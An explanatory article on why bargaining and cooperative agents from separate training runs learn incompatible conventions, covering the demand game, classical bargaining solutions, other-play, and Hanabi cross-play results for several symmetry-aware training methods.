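# Other-play and symmetry-aware training for bargaining agents that learn rival conventions

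## Bargaining agents trained apart, and the splits they may learn

Bargaining is the division of a gain that two parties can have only if they agree. A buyer and a seller both profit from a sale, and the price determines each one's share. Economists have theories of how such gains should or will be divided, and machine learning researchers now also train software agents to bargain over them. Agents from separate training runs can each learn a workable way to split the gain, yet fail to reach a deal with each other because their ways of splitting it don't match. Other-play, which randomly renames a partner's moves during training, is one of a family of methods meant to remove the shallowest of these mismatches, in which only the names of things differ.

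### Self-play and cross-play

Suppose a steelmaker and a carmaker each want an agent to negotiate supply contracts, but neither will show the other its training code. Each firm therefore simulates the negotiation and trains two policies together, one as seller and one as buyer. A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next move from what it has observed so far. Both policies start out making roughly random demands. When two demands are compatible, both sides earn a reward, and the learning algorithm makes those demands slightly more likely. After enough rounds, the two policies fit each other closely.

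This is self-play, which means training or testing an agent with partners from its own training run. The steelmaker then deploys its seller, the carmaker deploys its buyer, and the two agents meet for the first time with real contracts at stake. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) start from this situation in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They use "principals" for the people or companies that train agents and deploy them on their own behalf, and assume that the principals do not coordinate beforehand.

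The steelmaker can learn very little about that first meeting from a good self-play score. The relevant test is cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners from an independent training run. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends cross-play as the diagnostic for cooperative problems in which agents act separately, because two runs can earn equally high returns but learn policies that do not work together. Averaging the returns of the two runs cannot reveal this.

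Each run has learned a convention, one of several good ways to play a game, which works only if the partner follows it too. *ConventionPlay* (2026) formalizes this idea by treating each convention as a set of policies, so that the sets two agents belong to determine whether they will coordinate. In its example, an agent that speaks only English and one that speaks only French are both competent but cannot coordinate with each other. The sets may overlap, since a bilingual agent belongs to both. Some conventions also give everyone much higher rewards than others.

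Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich described the risk for self-driving cars in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018). Cars trained together in simulation may avoid each other perfectly but drive on the wrong side of the road for the country where they are used. In their traffic, navigation and risk-taking games, self-play could converge to incompatible conventions.

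Training agents separately does not always produce rival conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a cross-play test of driving agents transferred between Boston and Singapore, with five independently trained runs. Agents from different runs did about as well together as agents from the same run. Whether a task produces rival conventions therefore needs to be measured. They are unusually likely in bargaining, and a very small game shows why.

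### The demand game

In the demand game, two players each name a share of a pie worth 100, at the same time and without talking. If their demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, traces the game to a 1953 paper by the mathematician John Nash.

Say the seller asks for 60 and the buyer for 40. If the seller raises its demand to 61, the total passes 100 and the seller gets nothing. If it drops to 59, it gets 59. Either change leaves it with less, and the same is true for the buyer. The pair is thus a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The same reasoning applies to any demand *x* between 0 and 100 met by a demand of 100 − *x*, even when one side takes everything, because the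 other side then gets nothing whatever it asks. In whole numbers that makes 101 exact divisions, all of them equilibria. Both players demanding the full 100 is also an equilibrium, though it produces no deal.

A learning algorithm can settle on any of these splits. Once a pair of policies reaches 60 and 40, any small change by one side lowers that side's reward, so learning stops. It would have stopped just as readily at 45 and 55. The random starting point and the random moves of early training determine which split the pair reaches. Stastny and colleagues saw this in a small repeated bargaining game, where one algorithm settled on different efficient outcomes in different runs and the resulting agents then failed when paired with each other.

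Now imagine three runs of the demand game. Run A settles on 50 for the seller and 50 for the buyer, run B on 60 and 40, run C on 40 and 60. Pairing every seller with every buyer gives these joint payoffs:

| | Buyer from A (asks 50) | Buyer from B (asks 40) | Buyer from C (asks 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller from A (asks 50) | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Seller from B (asks 60) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Seller from C (asks 40) | 90 | 80 | 100 |

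The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which are all perfect. The other six cells hold cross-play scores, which average about 43. Three of these pairings end without a deal because each agent learned to expect either the larger share or an even one. In the other three, the agents reach a deal but leave part of the pie unclaimed. *ConventionPlay* uses a table of this form, called a cross-play matrix, to discover which conventions a population of trained agents has learned.

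Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two ways to reduce a bargaining problem's many answers to one. The first is to state general properties that a solution ought to have and deduce the answer from them. The second is to model the negotiation itself as a game and solve it. The demand game takes the second approach, but Nash had to add a rule to get a single answer. In the version that Kıbrıs describes, demands that are too large together lead to disagreement only with some probability *p*; otherwise both players get what they asked for. As *p* approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches a single split, now called the Nash solution. The plain game lacks this rule, so agents trained on it can settle on any of the 101 divisions.

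### Four rules for dividing a surplus

In most bargains, the two sides value what they are dividing differently. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the general model. Each agreement the two parties could reach is a point whose coordinates are the payoffs to player 1 and player 2, and these points form the feasible set, S. Another point, d, gives the payoffs if the parties fail to agree, and the pair (S, d) is a bargaining problem. S is usually assumed to be closed, bounded and convex, and to contain at least one agreement that beats d for both players. Convex means that the straight line between any two feasible points is also feasible. This holds if the parties can agree to toss a coin between two agreements and value the toss at its average payoff.

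Two negotiations with the same S and d count as the same problem, whether the parties are bargaining over steel or fishing rights. Kıbrıs notes that all the standard rules share this property and that critics have objected to it.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. Four such rules recur in the literature. In what follows, x₁ and x₂ are the players' payoffs at an agreement, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without one, and a₁ and a₂ are the most each player could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than with no agreement.

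| Rule | Outcome it selects |
|---|---|
| Nash | the largest product of gains, (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the highest point at which (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) |
| Egalitarian | the highest point at which x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂ |
| Utilitarian | the largest sum, x₁ + x₂ |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have gained, and the egalitarian rule gives both players the same absolute gain. The utilitarian rule does not depend on d, so it can leave one player worse off than if it had walked away, unless the choice is limited to agreements that beat d for both.

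Kıbrıs applies the rules to a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods. Both sides get zero if they disagree. If the Union's payoff is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select a tariff of one half. The utilitarian rule does not favor any tariff over another, because the payoffs always sum to 1. If the Union's payoff is doubled to 2(1 − *t*), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select one half. The egalitarian rule selects two thirds, where the two payoffs are equal. The utilitarian rule selects zero, which maximizes the sum 2 − *t* and gives everything to the Union.

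Theorists derive and compare these rules using general properties called axioms, one of which addresses whether that doubling should matter. Under this axiom, invariance to rescaling, multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them must not change the agreement. Its defenders argue that payoff numbers only encode a person's preferences, and that the same preferences can be written on many scales. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules satisfy the axiom. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules violate it because they compare one player's gains with the other's, which requires a common scale. Accepting the axiom therefore means taking a position on whether such comparisons make sense.

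All four rules satisfy symmetry, so it does not distinguish them. Symmetry requires that the players get equal payoffs if (b, a) is feasible whenever (a, b) is and d is the same for both. The utilitarian rule needs a tie-break to satisfy this when several agreements tie for the highest total payoff. Nash described the condition as expressing equality of bargaining skill. A stronger version, anonymity, also covers asymmetric problems. It requires that swapping the players' payoffs throughout the problem also swaps their payoffs in the agreement.

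The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Nash showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom along with symmetry, invariance to rescaling and efficiency (no other agreement is better for both). The proof rescales the payoffs so that d is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point then has payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between such a point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. In the larger problem, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also feasible in the original problem, independence of irrelevant alternatives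 makes it the answer there.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps three of Nash's axioms and replaces the fourth. The Nash rule can leave a player worse off when the available options improve. For example, suppose the extreme agreements pay (100, 0) and (0, 100) and a compromise pays (75, 75), with lotteries between them and nothing for either side if talks fail. The Nash rule picks the compromise. If the compromise pays (100, 70) instead, everything that was feasible before is still feasible, and neither player's best possible payoff has changed. Yet the Nash rule now picks (100, 70), and player 2 loses 5.

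Their substitute, individual monotonicity, rules this out. It requires that a player not end up worse off when the feasible set expands and the other player's best possible payoff stays the same. When this axiom replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies all the axioms. The proof that Kıbrıs gives is similar to Nash's. Both rescale the problem, find a symmetric problem whose solution is beyond dispute, and carry that solution over to the original. Nash's symmetric problem contains the original, while the one in the Kalai–Smorodinsky proof lies inside it. The two rules therefore agree on every symmetric problem and can differ only when the players' positions differ, for instance when one player is more risk-averse than the other.

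A stricter form of monotonicity requires that expanding the feasible set never hurt anyone, and of the four rules only the egalitarian one meets it. Suppose the best agreement in a problem pays (100, 100), and a new option is added that pays (200, 0). This doubles the most that player 1 could get, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives player 1 about 133 and player 2 about 67, which leaves player 2 worse off because of an option it would never have chosen. In an overview of these rules for machine learning, Stastny and colleagues state the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's monotonicity too broadly, as this example shows; the narrower statement is correct. The utilitarian rule fails both forms of monotonicity, though like the Nash and egalitarian rules it respects independence of irrelevant alternatives.

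Kıbrıs distinguishes between reading a bargaining solution as a forecast of what rational bargainers will do and reading it as a recommendation about what they should do. Both readings can apply to trained agents. A rule may describe the outcome that self-play happens to reach, or a firm may build the rule into the training objective because its managers think it fair. In the second case, Stastny and colleagues use the term welfare function for a formula that scores outcomes for the players jointly. They use normative disagreement for cases where principals have trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

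### Relabelings

Some mismatches between agents come only from an arbitrary choice between equivalent conventions. Suppose two cars approach each other on an unmarked road, and each driver keeps to their own left or right. If both make the same choice they pass, and otherwise they crash. This description stays true if the words "left" and "right" are swapped throughout. A relabeling, or symmetry, is a renaming of actions, observations, states or players that leaves the rules and payoffs of a game unchanged. The swap is a symmetry of this game, and it turns the convention "keep left" into "keep right". If a ditch runs along one side of the road, and cars keeping to that side sometimes lose a wheel, the swap is no longer a symmetry because it would move the ditch. The two conventions then differ in substance, and one is better.

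Relabeling can also exchange the players. In the demand game with a pie that both sides value alike, renaming the demands does not make different splits equivalent, since a demand of 60 yields 60 under any name. But the seller and the buyer face identical rules, so exchanging them leaves the game unchanged. The exchange turns the 60–40 convention of run B into the 40–60 convention of run C and leaves the even split of run A as it is. No relabeling turns 60–40 into 70–30 or 50–50. If the buyer values each slice differently from the seller, for example because extra slices are worth less and less to it, exchanging the players changes the payoffs, and even 60–40 and 40–60 are no longer relabelings of each other.

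*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains the failure of self-play by grouping a game's best policies into families, in which relabeling the game can turn any policy into any other. Self-play settles on one member of a family arbitrarily, and the training objective does not specify which. This explains how two cars could learn to drive on opposite sides of the road. It is less clear that it explains why a seller trained to the Nash solution and a buyer trained to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fail to close a deal, since their disagreement may be about substance rather than labels.

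## The ten-lever game: how other-play works

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces its method with a game that shows how relabelings cause trouble, even when players have nothing to divide. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers at the same time, without talking. The pair earns 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers carry no number or color that both players would recognize, so the strangers can only guess. Their chance of matching is one in ten, which gives an expected reward of 0.1.

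The task is an example of zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating at the first meeting with a partner one has never trained with.

Hu and colleagues then cut the payoff of one lever to 0.9. If both players guess among the nine levers that still pay 1, they match one time in nine and expect about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they match every time and earn 0.9. Making one lever worse raises two strangers' expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.9 because both can now single out the same lever. Even if that lever paid only 0.12, choosing it would still beat guessing among the other nine.

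*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an everyday version of the lever game. Two robots on a collision course can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Swerving requires them to coordinate on a side, like drivers on an unmarked road. Slowing down takes a little longer but works without any agreement, much like choosing the 0.9 lever.

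### Why self-play passes over the 0.9 lever

Two players trained in the same run can settle on a lever together. Early on, each pulls more or less at random. A lever's expected reward for player 1 is the points it gives multiplied by the chance that player 2 pulls it. Suppose player 2 happens to pull lever 3 on 12% of turns and every other lever on about 10%. Player 1's expected reward is then 0.12 for lever 3 and about 0.09 for the 0.9 lever. Player 1 shifts toward lever 3, which raises that lever's expected reward for player 2, and the process continues until both players always pull it and earn 1 point every time.

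In another run, the early noise may favor lever 7. Two agents from independent runs therefore match only about one time in nine. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). Their self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with self-play agents from other runs. Their other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs. The 0.9 lever is the only one that a method maximizing team reward in self-play would never choose.

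### The two objectives

J(π¹, π²) is the expected total reward when player 1 follows policy π¹ and player 2 follows policy π². Φ is the set of all the game's relabelings, and φ is one of them. Applying φ to a policy π gives a renamed policy, φ(π). If π pulls lever 3 and φ turns 3 into 7, then φ(π) pulls lever 7. In longer games φ also renames what an agent observes, so φ(π) responds to a renamed history with the renamed version of what π does after the original history.

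In the lever game, Φ contains all 362,880 relabelings of the nine levers that pay 1. The 0.9 lever keeps its label because swapping it with another lever would change the payoffs.

| | Self-play | Other-play |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to maximize | J(π¹, π²) | the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ |
| Value of "both pull lever 3" | 1 | 1/9, about 0.11 |
| Value of "both pull the 0.9 lever" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
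| Best policy | any one of the nine levers that pay 1 | the 0.9 lever |

Relabeling the levers leaves the game unchanged only when it applies to both players at once. If both move from lever 3 to lever 7, they still match. Other-play relabels the levers for the partner alone. If a pair relied on lever 3, the partner is now equally likely to pull any of the nine interchangeable levers, and the pair's expected value falls to one ninth. A pair that relied on the 0.9 lever still gets 0.9.

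Under this objective, the value depends only on the probability *q* with which each player pulls the 0.9 lever, not on how the player spreads its other pulls among the remaining nine levers. If both players use the same *q*, the value is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9. It is 0.9 when *q* is 1, about 0.11 when *q* is 0, and slightly below 0.1 at its lowest point in between.

The dip matters for training because two agents that guess among the nine levers have no reason to change. If the partner never pulls the 0.9 lever, pulling it earns nothing, and it becomes the better choice only once the partner pulls it more than about 11% of the time. A learner that starts at exactly 10% on every lever and follows the slope would drift the wrong way. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained did reach the 0.9 lever, but the objective only makes pulling it the best policy and doesn't guarantee that the learning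 algorithm will find it.

### The proof that arbitrary choices average out

The other-play objective relabels one player and leaves the other alone, which looks lopsided. Hu and colleagues prove that its value is the same as if both players had their policies randomly relabeled. Let π_Φ stand for the case in which each player, before the game starts, draws its own relabeling from Φ at random, applies it to its policy, and keeps to the result until the game ends. The proof has four lines:

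1. Other-play value of π = average over φ₂ of J(π¹, φ₂(π²))
2. = average over φ₁ and φ₂ of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²)))
3. = average over φ₁ and φ₂ of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))
4. = J(π_Φ)

Line 1 is the definition. Line 2 applies an extra relabeling, φ₁, to both players. This doesn't change the expected reward, because the game is the same under new names. Since that is true for every φ₁, averaging over all of them doesn't change the expected reward either. Treutlein and colleagues prove this for games of any length. They go through a game one move at a time and show that every possible course of play is as likely under the original policies as its renamed version is under the renamed policies, and that both earn the same reward.

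Line 3 drops φ₁ from the second player. For any fixed φ₁, as φ₂ runs through all of Φ, the combination "first φ₂, then φ₁" also hits each relabeling exactly once, just as a well-shuffled deck of cards stays equally random after one more fixed rearrangement. This works because combining two relabelings gives another relabeling, and any relabeling can be undone. The only φ₂ that produces a given target relabeling is the target followed by the reverse of φ₁. Hu and colleagues justify the step in a single sentence, by saying that relabelings are one-to-one. Treutlein and colleagues supply the missing part by proving that combinations and reversals of relabelings are themselves relabelings.

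In line 4, each player has its own independent random relabeling, which is how π_Φ was defined.

The convention "both pull lever 3" has the same match probability under the original objective and in the mixture. Under the original objective, player 1 pulls lever 3 and the partner pulls any of the nine levers with equal chance, so they match with probability 1/9. In the mixture, each player pulls any of the nine with equal chance. They match on each particular lever with probability 1/81, which adds up to 1/9 over the nine levers.

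Other-play therefore ranks policies by how well they do after every arbitrary choice between equivalent options has averaged out. Treutlein and colleagues add that a single policy that randomizes as it acts can reproduce the mixture exactly. At least one of the best policies under other-play therefore treats equivalent options alike.

### Training through shuffled controls

Training can sample the 362,880 relabelings instead of computing the average over all of them. Suppose each player sits at a panel with ten buttons. At the start of each episode (one complete play of the game), the simulator rewires each panel at random, and the wiring stays fixed until the episode ends. Buttons 1 to 9 connect in random order to the nine levers that pay 1, and button 10 always connects to the 0.9 lever. Player 1's button 3 may work lever 7 while player 2's button 3 works lever 5.

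In this setup, no habit involving buttons 1 to 9 can help the pair. Two players who both always press button 3 still match only one time in nine. They always match if they both press button 10.

In longer games, each agent's observations also need translating. Treutlein and colleagues' code translates each observation into the agent's private names before passing it to the agent's neural network, then translates the chosen action back into the game's names.

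The two panels must get separate wirings. If both had the same wiring, button 3 would always match button 3, and the agents would be back in ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues describe the procedure as a special form of domain randomization, which varies irrelevant details of a simulator, such as a camera's angle, so that a policy does not learn to depend on them.

Other-play changes only the simulator, so a designer can add it to almost any self-play algorithm. If the relabelings may also exchange the players, as in Treutlein and colleagues' definition but not Hu and colleagues', the best policy may have to randomize. Many standard methods for cooperative games are built to find policies that don't, so Treutlein and colleagues trained with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

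### Why a population of self-play partners does not help

An alternative is to train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that it learns to coordinate with all of them. *PopGen* (2026) describes a current form of this approach. The designer freezes a set of partner policies and trains one agent with them, choosing partners more often when the agent does badly with them.

If an agent trains with partners from self-play runs of the lever game, every partner pulls a lever that pays 1, so the 0.9 lever earns nothing with any of them. Sampling the difficult partners more often can't change that, because the 0.9 lever earns zero with every partner. If the other nine levers are equally common among the partners, each earns 1/9 on average, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the agent would learn to choose among them at random. In a real population, some lever will be slightly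 more common by chance. The agent will then favor that lever, while a second designer's agent will favor whichever lever is most common in its own training population.

Adding a partner that pulls the 0.9 lever is not enough either. With ten equally likely partners, one for each lever, pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.09 on average, while pulling any other lever earns 0.1.

Hu and colleagues tried a different kind of population, in which several agents learn together by playing with one another. In the lever game, each group would settle on one lever, and separately trained groups would settle on different ones. The researchers also tried k-level reasoning, where each agent learns the best reply to a simpler one and the simplest plays at random. Against a random partner, a lever with a reward of 1 yields 0.1 on average and the odd lever yields 0.09, so the first learner picks a lever with a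 reward of 1, and every later learner matches it. Hu and colleagues concluded in hindsight that these approaches were bound to fail in the lever game.

Population training produces a good reply to the partners in its population, while other-play produces a policy that does well if the partner's designer also used other-play. In the lever game, an other-play agent paired with a self-play agent would earn nothing, so whether to pull the 0.9 lever depends on what the other designer does.

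### Is other-play the best rule for both designers?

Hu and colleagues treat the choice of training method as a game. Two designers each choose a learning rule, which takes in a game and returns a policy. A pair of rules is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can raise their expected reward by switching rules while the other does not. They claim that if one designer uses other-play, other-play is also the best choice for the other, and that no meta-equilibrium has a higher expected reward than the one in which both use it.

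Suppose two car manufacturers agree on a learning rule but number the levers separately, so that lever 3 in one firm's files may be lever 8 in the other's. No rule can then direct both firms to the same one of the nine levers. Whatever the rule returns, each firm's choice is spread evenly over all the equivalent options. The firms are in effect playing mixtures of relabeled policies, and by the proof above, the value of two such mixtures is the other-play value. Other-play maximizes that value, so if one firm switches to a different rule, the resulting pair of policies can't do better.

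Treutlein and colleagues formalized this setting as the label-free coordination problem, where the goal is to find one learning algorithm for players who train separately and share no labels for the parts of the game. Each designer receives its own randomly relabeled copy of the game, trains policies for all the players, and keeps only the one for its own agent.

The firms must agree on other-play, but they don't have to share code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in a cooperative game called Yokai, with eleven versions of other-play that differed in network type and training details. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, and agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error. All eleven versions were variants of one base algorithm, so agents built from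 scratch might differ more.

The claim also rests on three premises: known symmetries, one shared reward, and a single best policy.

Hu and colleagues assume that the designer gives the algorithm a correct list of the game's symmetries, and a mistake in that list can undo the method. If one designer overlooks that lever 9 is interchangeable with levers 1 to 8, lever 9 keeps its label during training and pays 1, so other-play chooses it. A designer who overlooks lever 4 instead gets an agent that always pulls lever 4, and the two agents never match. If a designer wrongly lists the 0.9 lever as interchangeable with the rest, every policy scores about 0.099 in training, and the agent has no reason to prefer any lever. Finding the symmetries automatically is hard in general. Treutlein and colleagues note that it is as difficult as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks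 are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Even a complete list helps only as far as the game has symmetries, as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also points out.

Other-play assumes a shared reward, which bargaining lacks. In the lever game, anything that helps one player helps the other equally, so a designer who switches rules alone cannot gain. In the demand game, the seller's favorite division, 100 for itself and nothing for the buyer, is the buyer's worst. The firms have no common quantity to maximize, so "the best rule for both" is undefined until someone decides how to weigh one firm's gain against the other's. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) adapts other-play to conflicting rewards by having each agent maximize its own return under random relabelings, but Hu and colleagues' proof of the best joint rule does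 not cover that version.

Hu and colleagues never state the premise that there is a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues showed that the proof needs this premise and that the premise can fail even in a fully cooperative game. It also fails in bargaining, even if both firms agree to restore a shared reward by training their agents on the sum of the two payoffs. In the demand game, every exact division of the pie adds up to 100, so all 101 tie for best. Training on the product of the gains would single out the even split, but only if both firms chose the product.

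The demand game's symmetries are known, as other-play requires, but they are of almost no use to it. Different demands pay different amounts, so the only relabeling that Hu and colleagues' definition allows is the one that changes nothing, and averaging over it returns the self-play objective. Two firms that both use this version of other-play can therefore still end up with any of the same 101 divisions as before. The only other symmetry is exchanging the seller and the buyer, which Treutlein and colleagues' definition allows.

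## Hanabi and Yokai: symmetry-aware training tested between training runs

The ten-lever game is small enough to solve on paper. Most tests of other-play and its successors instead use Hanabi, a cooperative card game with far too many situations to list. The players share a score, so they benefit from helping each other, but the rules limit what they can tell one another.

### Hanabi and its colors

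In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck holds 50 cards in five colors, ranked 1 to 5, and the players try to build one stack per color in rank order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or spends a shared token to give a hint. A hint names a color or a rank and identifies every matching card in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens, and each discard restores one. Three misplayed cards end the game, which players call bombing out. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25, although some deck orders make that impossible.

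Because hints are scarce, agents trained together give them extra meanings. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted the fifth color to tell its partner to discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Hanabi's five colors can be renamed in 120 ways without changing the game, as long as the deck and the hints use the same names. The ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. Other-play gives each agent its own random color names for each game, much as the simulator rewired the lever panels. A code that depends on which color a hint names then stops working during training.

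### The 2020 scores

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder, at the time the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version with an auxiliary task that trains the network to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each method, they trained 12 models, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and then paired the models with one another.

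| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores barely differed, but the base agents lost about nine tenths of their score when they played with agents from other training runs. Other-play recovered much of the loss. The auxiliary task recovered slightly more without using symmetry, so color codes were only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues attribute this result to the task encouraging agents to act on what they know about their cards. Network size also mattered. With the simplest design, other-play agents from different runs cooperated almost perfectly, but larger networks developed more varied strategies and their cross-play scores fell.

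The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong published self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that a lucky deck could not favor either method. People averaged 15.75 points and bombed out in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

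This was a small test, and Hu and colleagues call its results preliminary. It also shows that a high cross-play score with agents trained by the same method does not guarantee good play with other partners. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, and it still did badly with people.

### Conventions that survive a color shuffle

The best agent trained with other-play alone gave color hints that were easy to understand. It used them to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down the meaning of a rank hint that followed. Its worst partner, trained by the same method, used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card".

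Shuffling the colors cannot break that habit, because a convention in which every color means the same thing stays the same after any renaming. Other-play therefore does not penalize it. Another training run could choose the fourth card instead, and no renaming of colors turns one convention into the other. Other-play removes only the arbitrary choices covered by the designer's list of symmetries.

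The cooking game Overcooked V2 gives a similar lesson. Two agents cook soup together, and in one layout only one of them knows the recipe. An earlier study trained agents there with other-play, shuffling the names of two ingredients, and reported a cross-play score of 47. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports 116.8 for other-play with the same ingredient shuffle. The paper attributes the gain to centering each agent's view on the agent itself. In the earlier setup, the view sat inside a fixed map of the kitchen, and agents formed extra conventions around particular places on the map. The two setups differ enough that the paper treats the older score only as a reference.

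### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-play trains an agent on many renamed versions of a game so that it learns that the names don't matter. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built this symmetry into the network. A policy is equivariant if renaming what it observes renames its action in the same way and changes nothing else. For instance, if it would hint red in some situation, it must hint blue in the same situation with red and blue exchanged.

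Their method can turn any network ψ into an equivariant one. Let G be a set of renamings, x an observation, and g⁻¹ the reverse of the renaming g. The new network is

S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum over all g in G of g⁻¹(ψ(g(x))).

The method makes one copy of the observation for each renaming in G, runs the original network on every copy, translates each output back into the original names, and averages the results. Renaming the observation beforehand only changes the order of the copies, so the average comes out the same except for the renaming. As in the proof for other-play, this works only if combining two renamings in G always gives another one in G.

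Running all 120 color renamings would have taken a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used sets of 5 and 10. They could apply the averaging to trained agents without changing the weights. With 10 renamings, the cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents rose from 15.32 to 16.48, and their bomb-out rate fell from 30.8% to 24.6%. Agents trained with independent Q-learning, a simpler method, rose from 10.53 to 13.62. The 2020 base agents rose only from 2.52 to 3.61.

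The other-play agents improved when the symmetry was enforced more strictly, which suggests that training had not made them fully equivariant, even though it had covered every color renaming. But they gained about one point, and they scored nearly 24 with their own training partners. Most of the gap between training partners and partners from other runs remained, as expected if conventions like "any color hint means play your fifth card" cause much of it. Equivariance alone also does not make an agent a good partner, since an agent that chooses every move at random is perfectly equivariant.

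Off-belief learning, a different approach that doesn't use a list of symmetries, had already reached 23.77 in cross-play, and the averaging raised this only to 23.89. The method trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. If that policy plays at random, a hint shows only which cards match, so there is no hidden code to learn.

### Learning symmetries from scores

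A designer who does not know a game's symmetries could try to find them by experiment. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider class of renamings. An expected return symmetry turns every best self-play policy into another best self-play policy, whether or not it leaves the game's rules intact. The definition considers only policies that occasionally try every move and choose better moves more often. Without this restriction, a renaming could qualify even if it scrambled an agent's replies in situations that its training partner never creates.

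Suppose two players can match on A, which gives 1 point immediately, or on B, which gives 1 point a round later. Swapping A and B is an expected return symmetry because both conventions give the same total reward, as the exact splits do in the demand game. The swap is not a relabeling, because it changes when the reward arrives.

In Hanabi, each designer in the experiment followed these steps:

1. Train six policies in self-play and freeze them.
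2. Pick two of the 20 possible moves and swap them, so that a policy that would have made one now makes the other.
3. Train a small network to translate the observations so that the frozen policies still score well despite the swap.
4. Repeat this for 64 of the 190 possible swaps and keep the 11 translations that preserve the score best.
5. Refine these so that combining or reversing them also preserves the score, and then train new agents with other-play, using the 11 renamings in place of the color shuffle.

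The swaps may exchange a color hint with a rank hint, which no color shuffle can do. The learned renamings were approximate. Policies that scored 24.04 on their own averaged 23.32 after one renaming and 20.94 after three in a row.

Five designers worked separately in this way, each with its own set of renamings. Their agents scored 21.64 in cross-play, while agents from the same underlying learner scored 4.02 without other-play and 8.61 with other-play over all 120 color renamings. Self-play scores stayed near 24 throughout. Eleven approximate renamings that the designers had found themselves improved cross-play more than all 120 exact ones, presumably because they exposed agents to more varied conventions.

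The result was much weaker in another Overcooked V2 layout, where the new method raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered self-play from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because self-play fell. Muglich and colleagues also note that the method depends heavily on the policies a designer uses to learn the renamings.

### Training with a large bonus for randomness

The strongest Hanabi results come from changing one setting in a standard algorithm. Many learning methods add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices, so that it keeps exploring. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger bonus than usual. After training, each agent always took its most likely action, to remove the randomness.

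A three-action game illustrates the idea. Two players earn 2 each if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 each if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, both earn 1. Self-play settles on the first or the second action. Players from separate self-play runs average zero when paired, so the third action is best for them.

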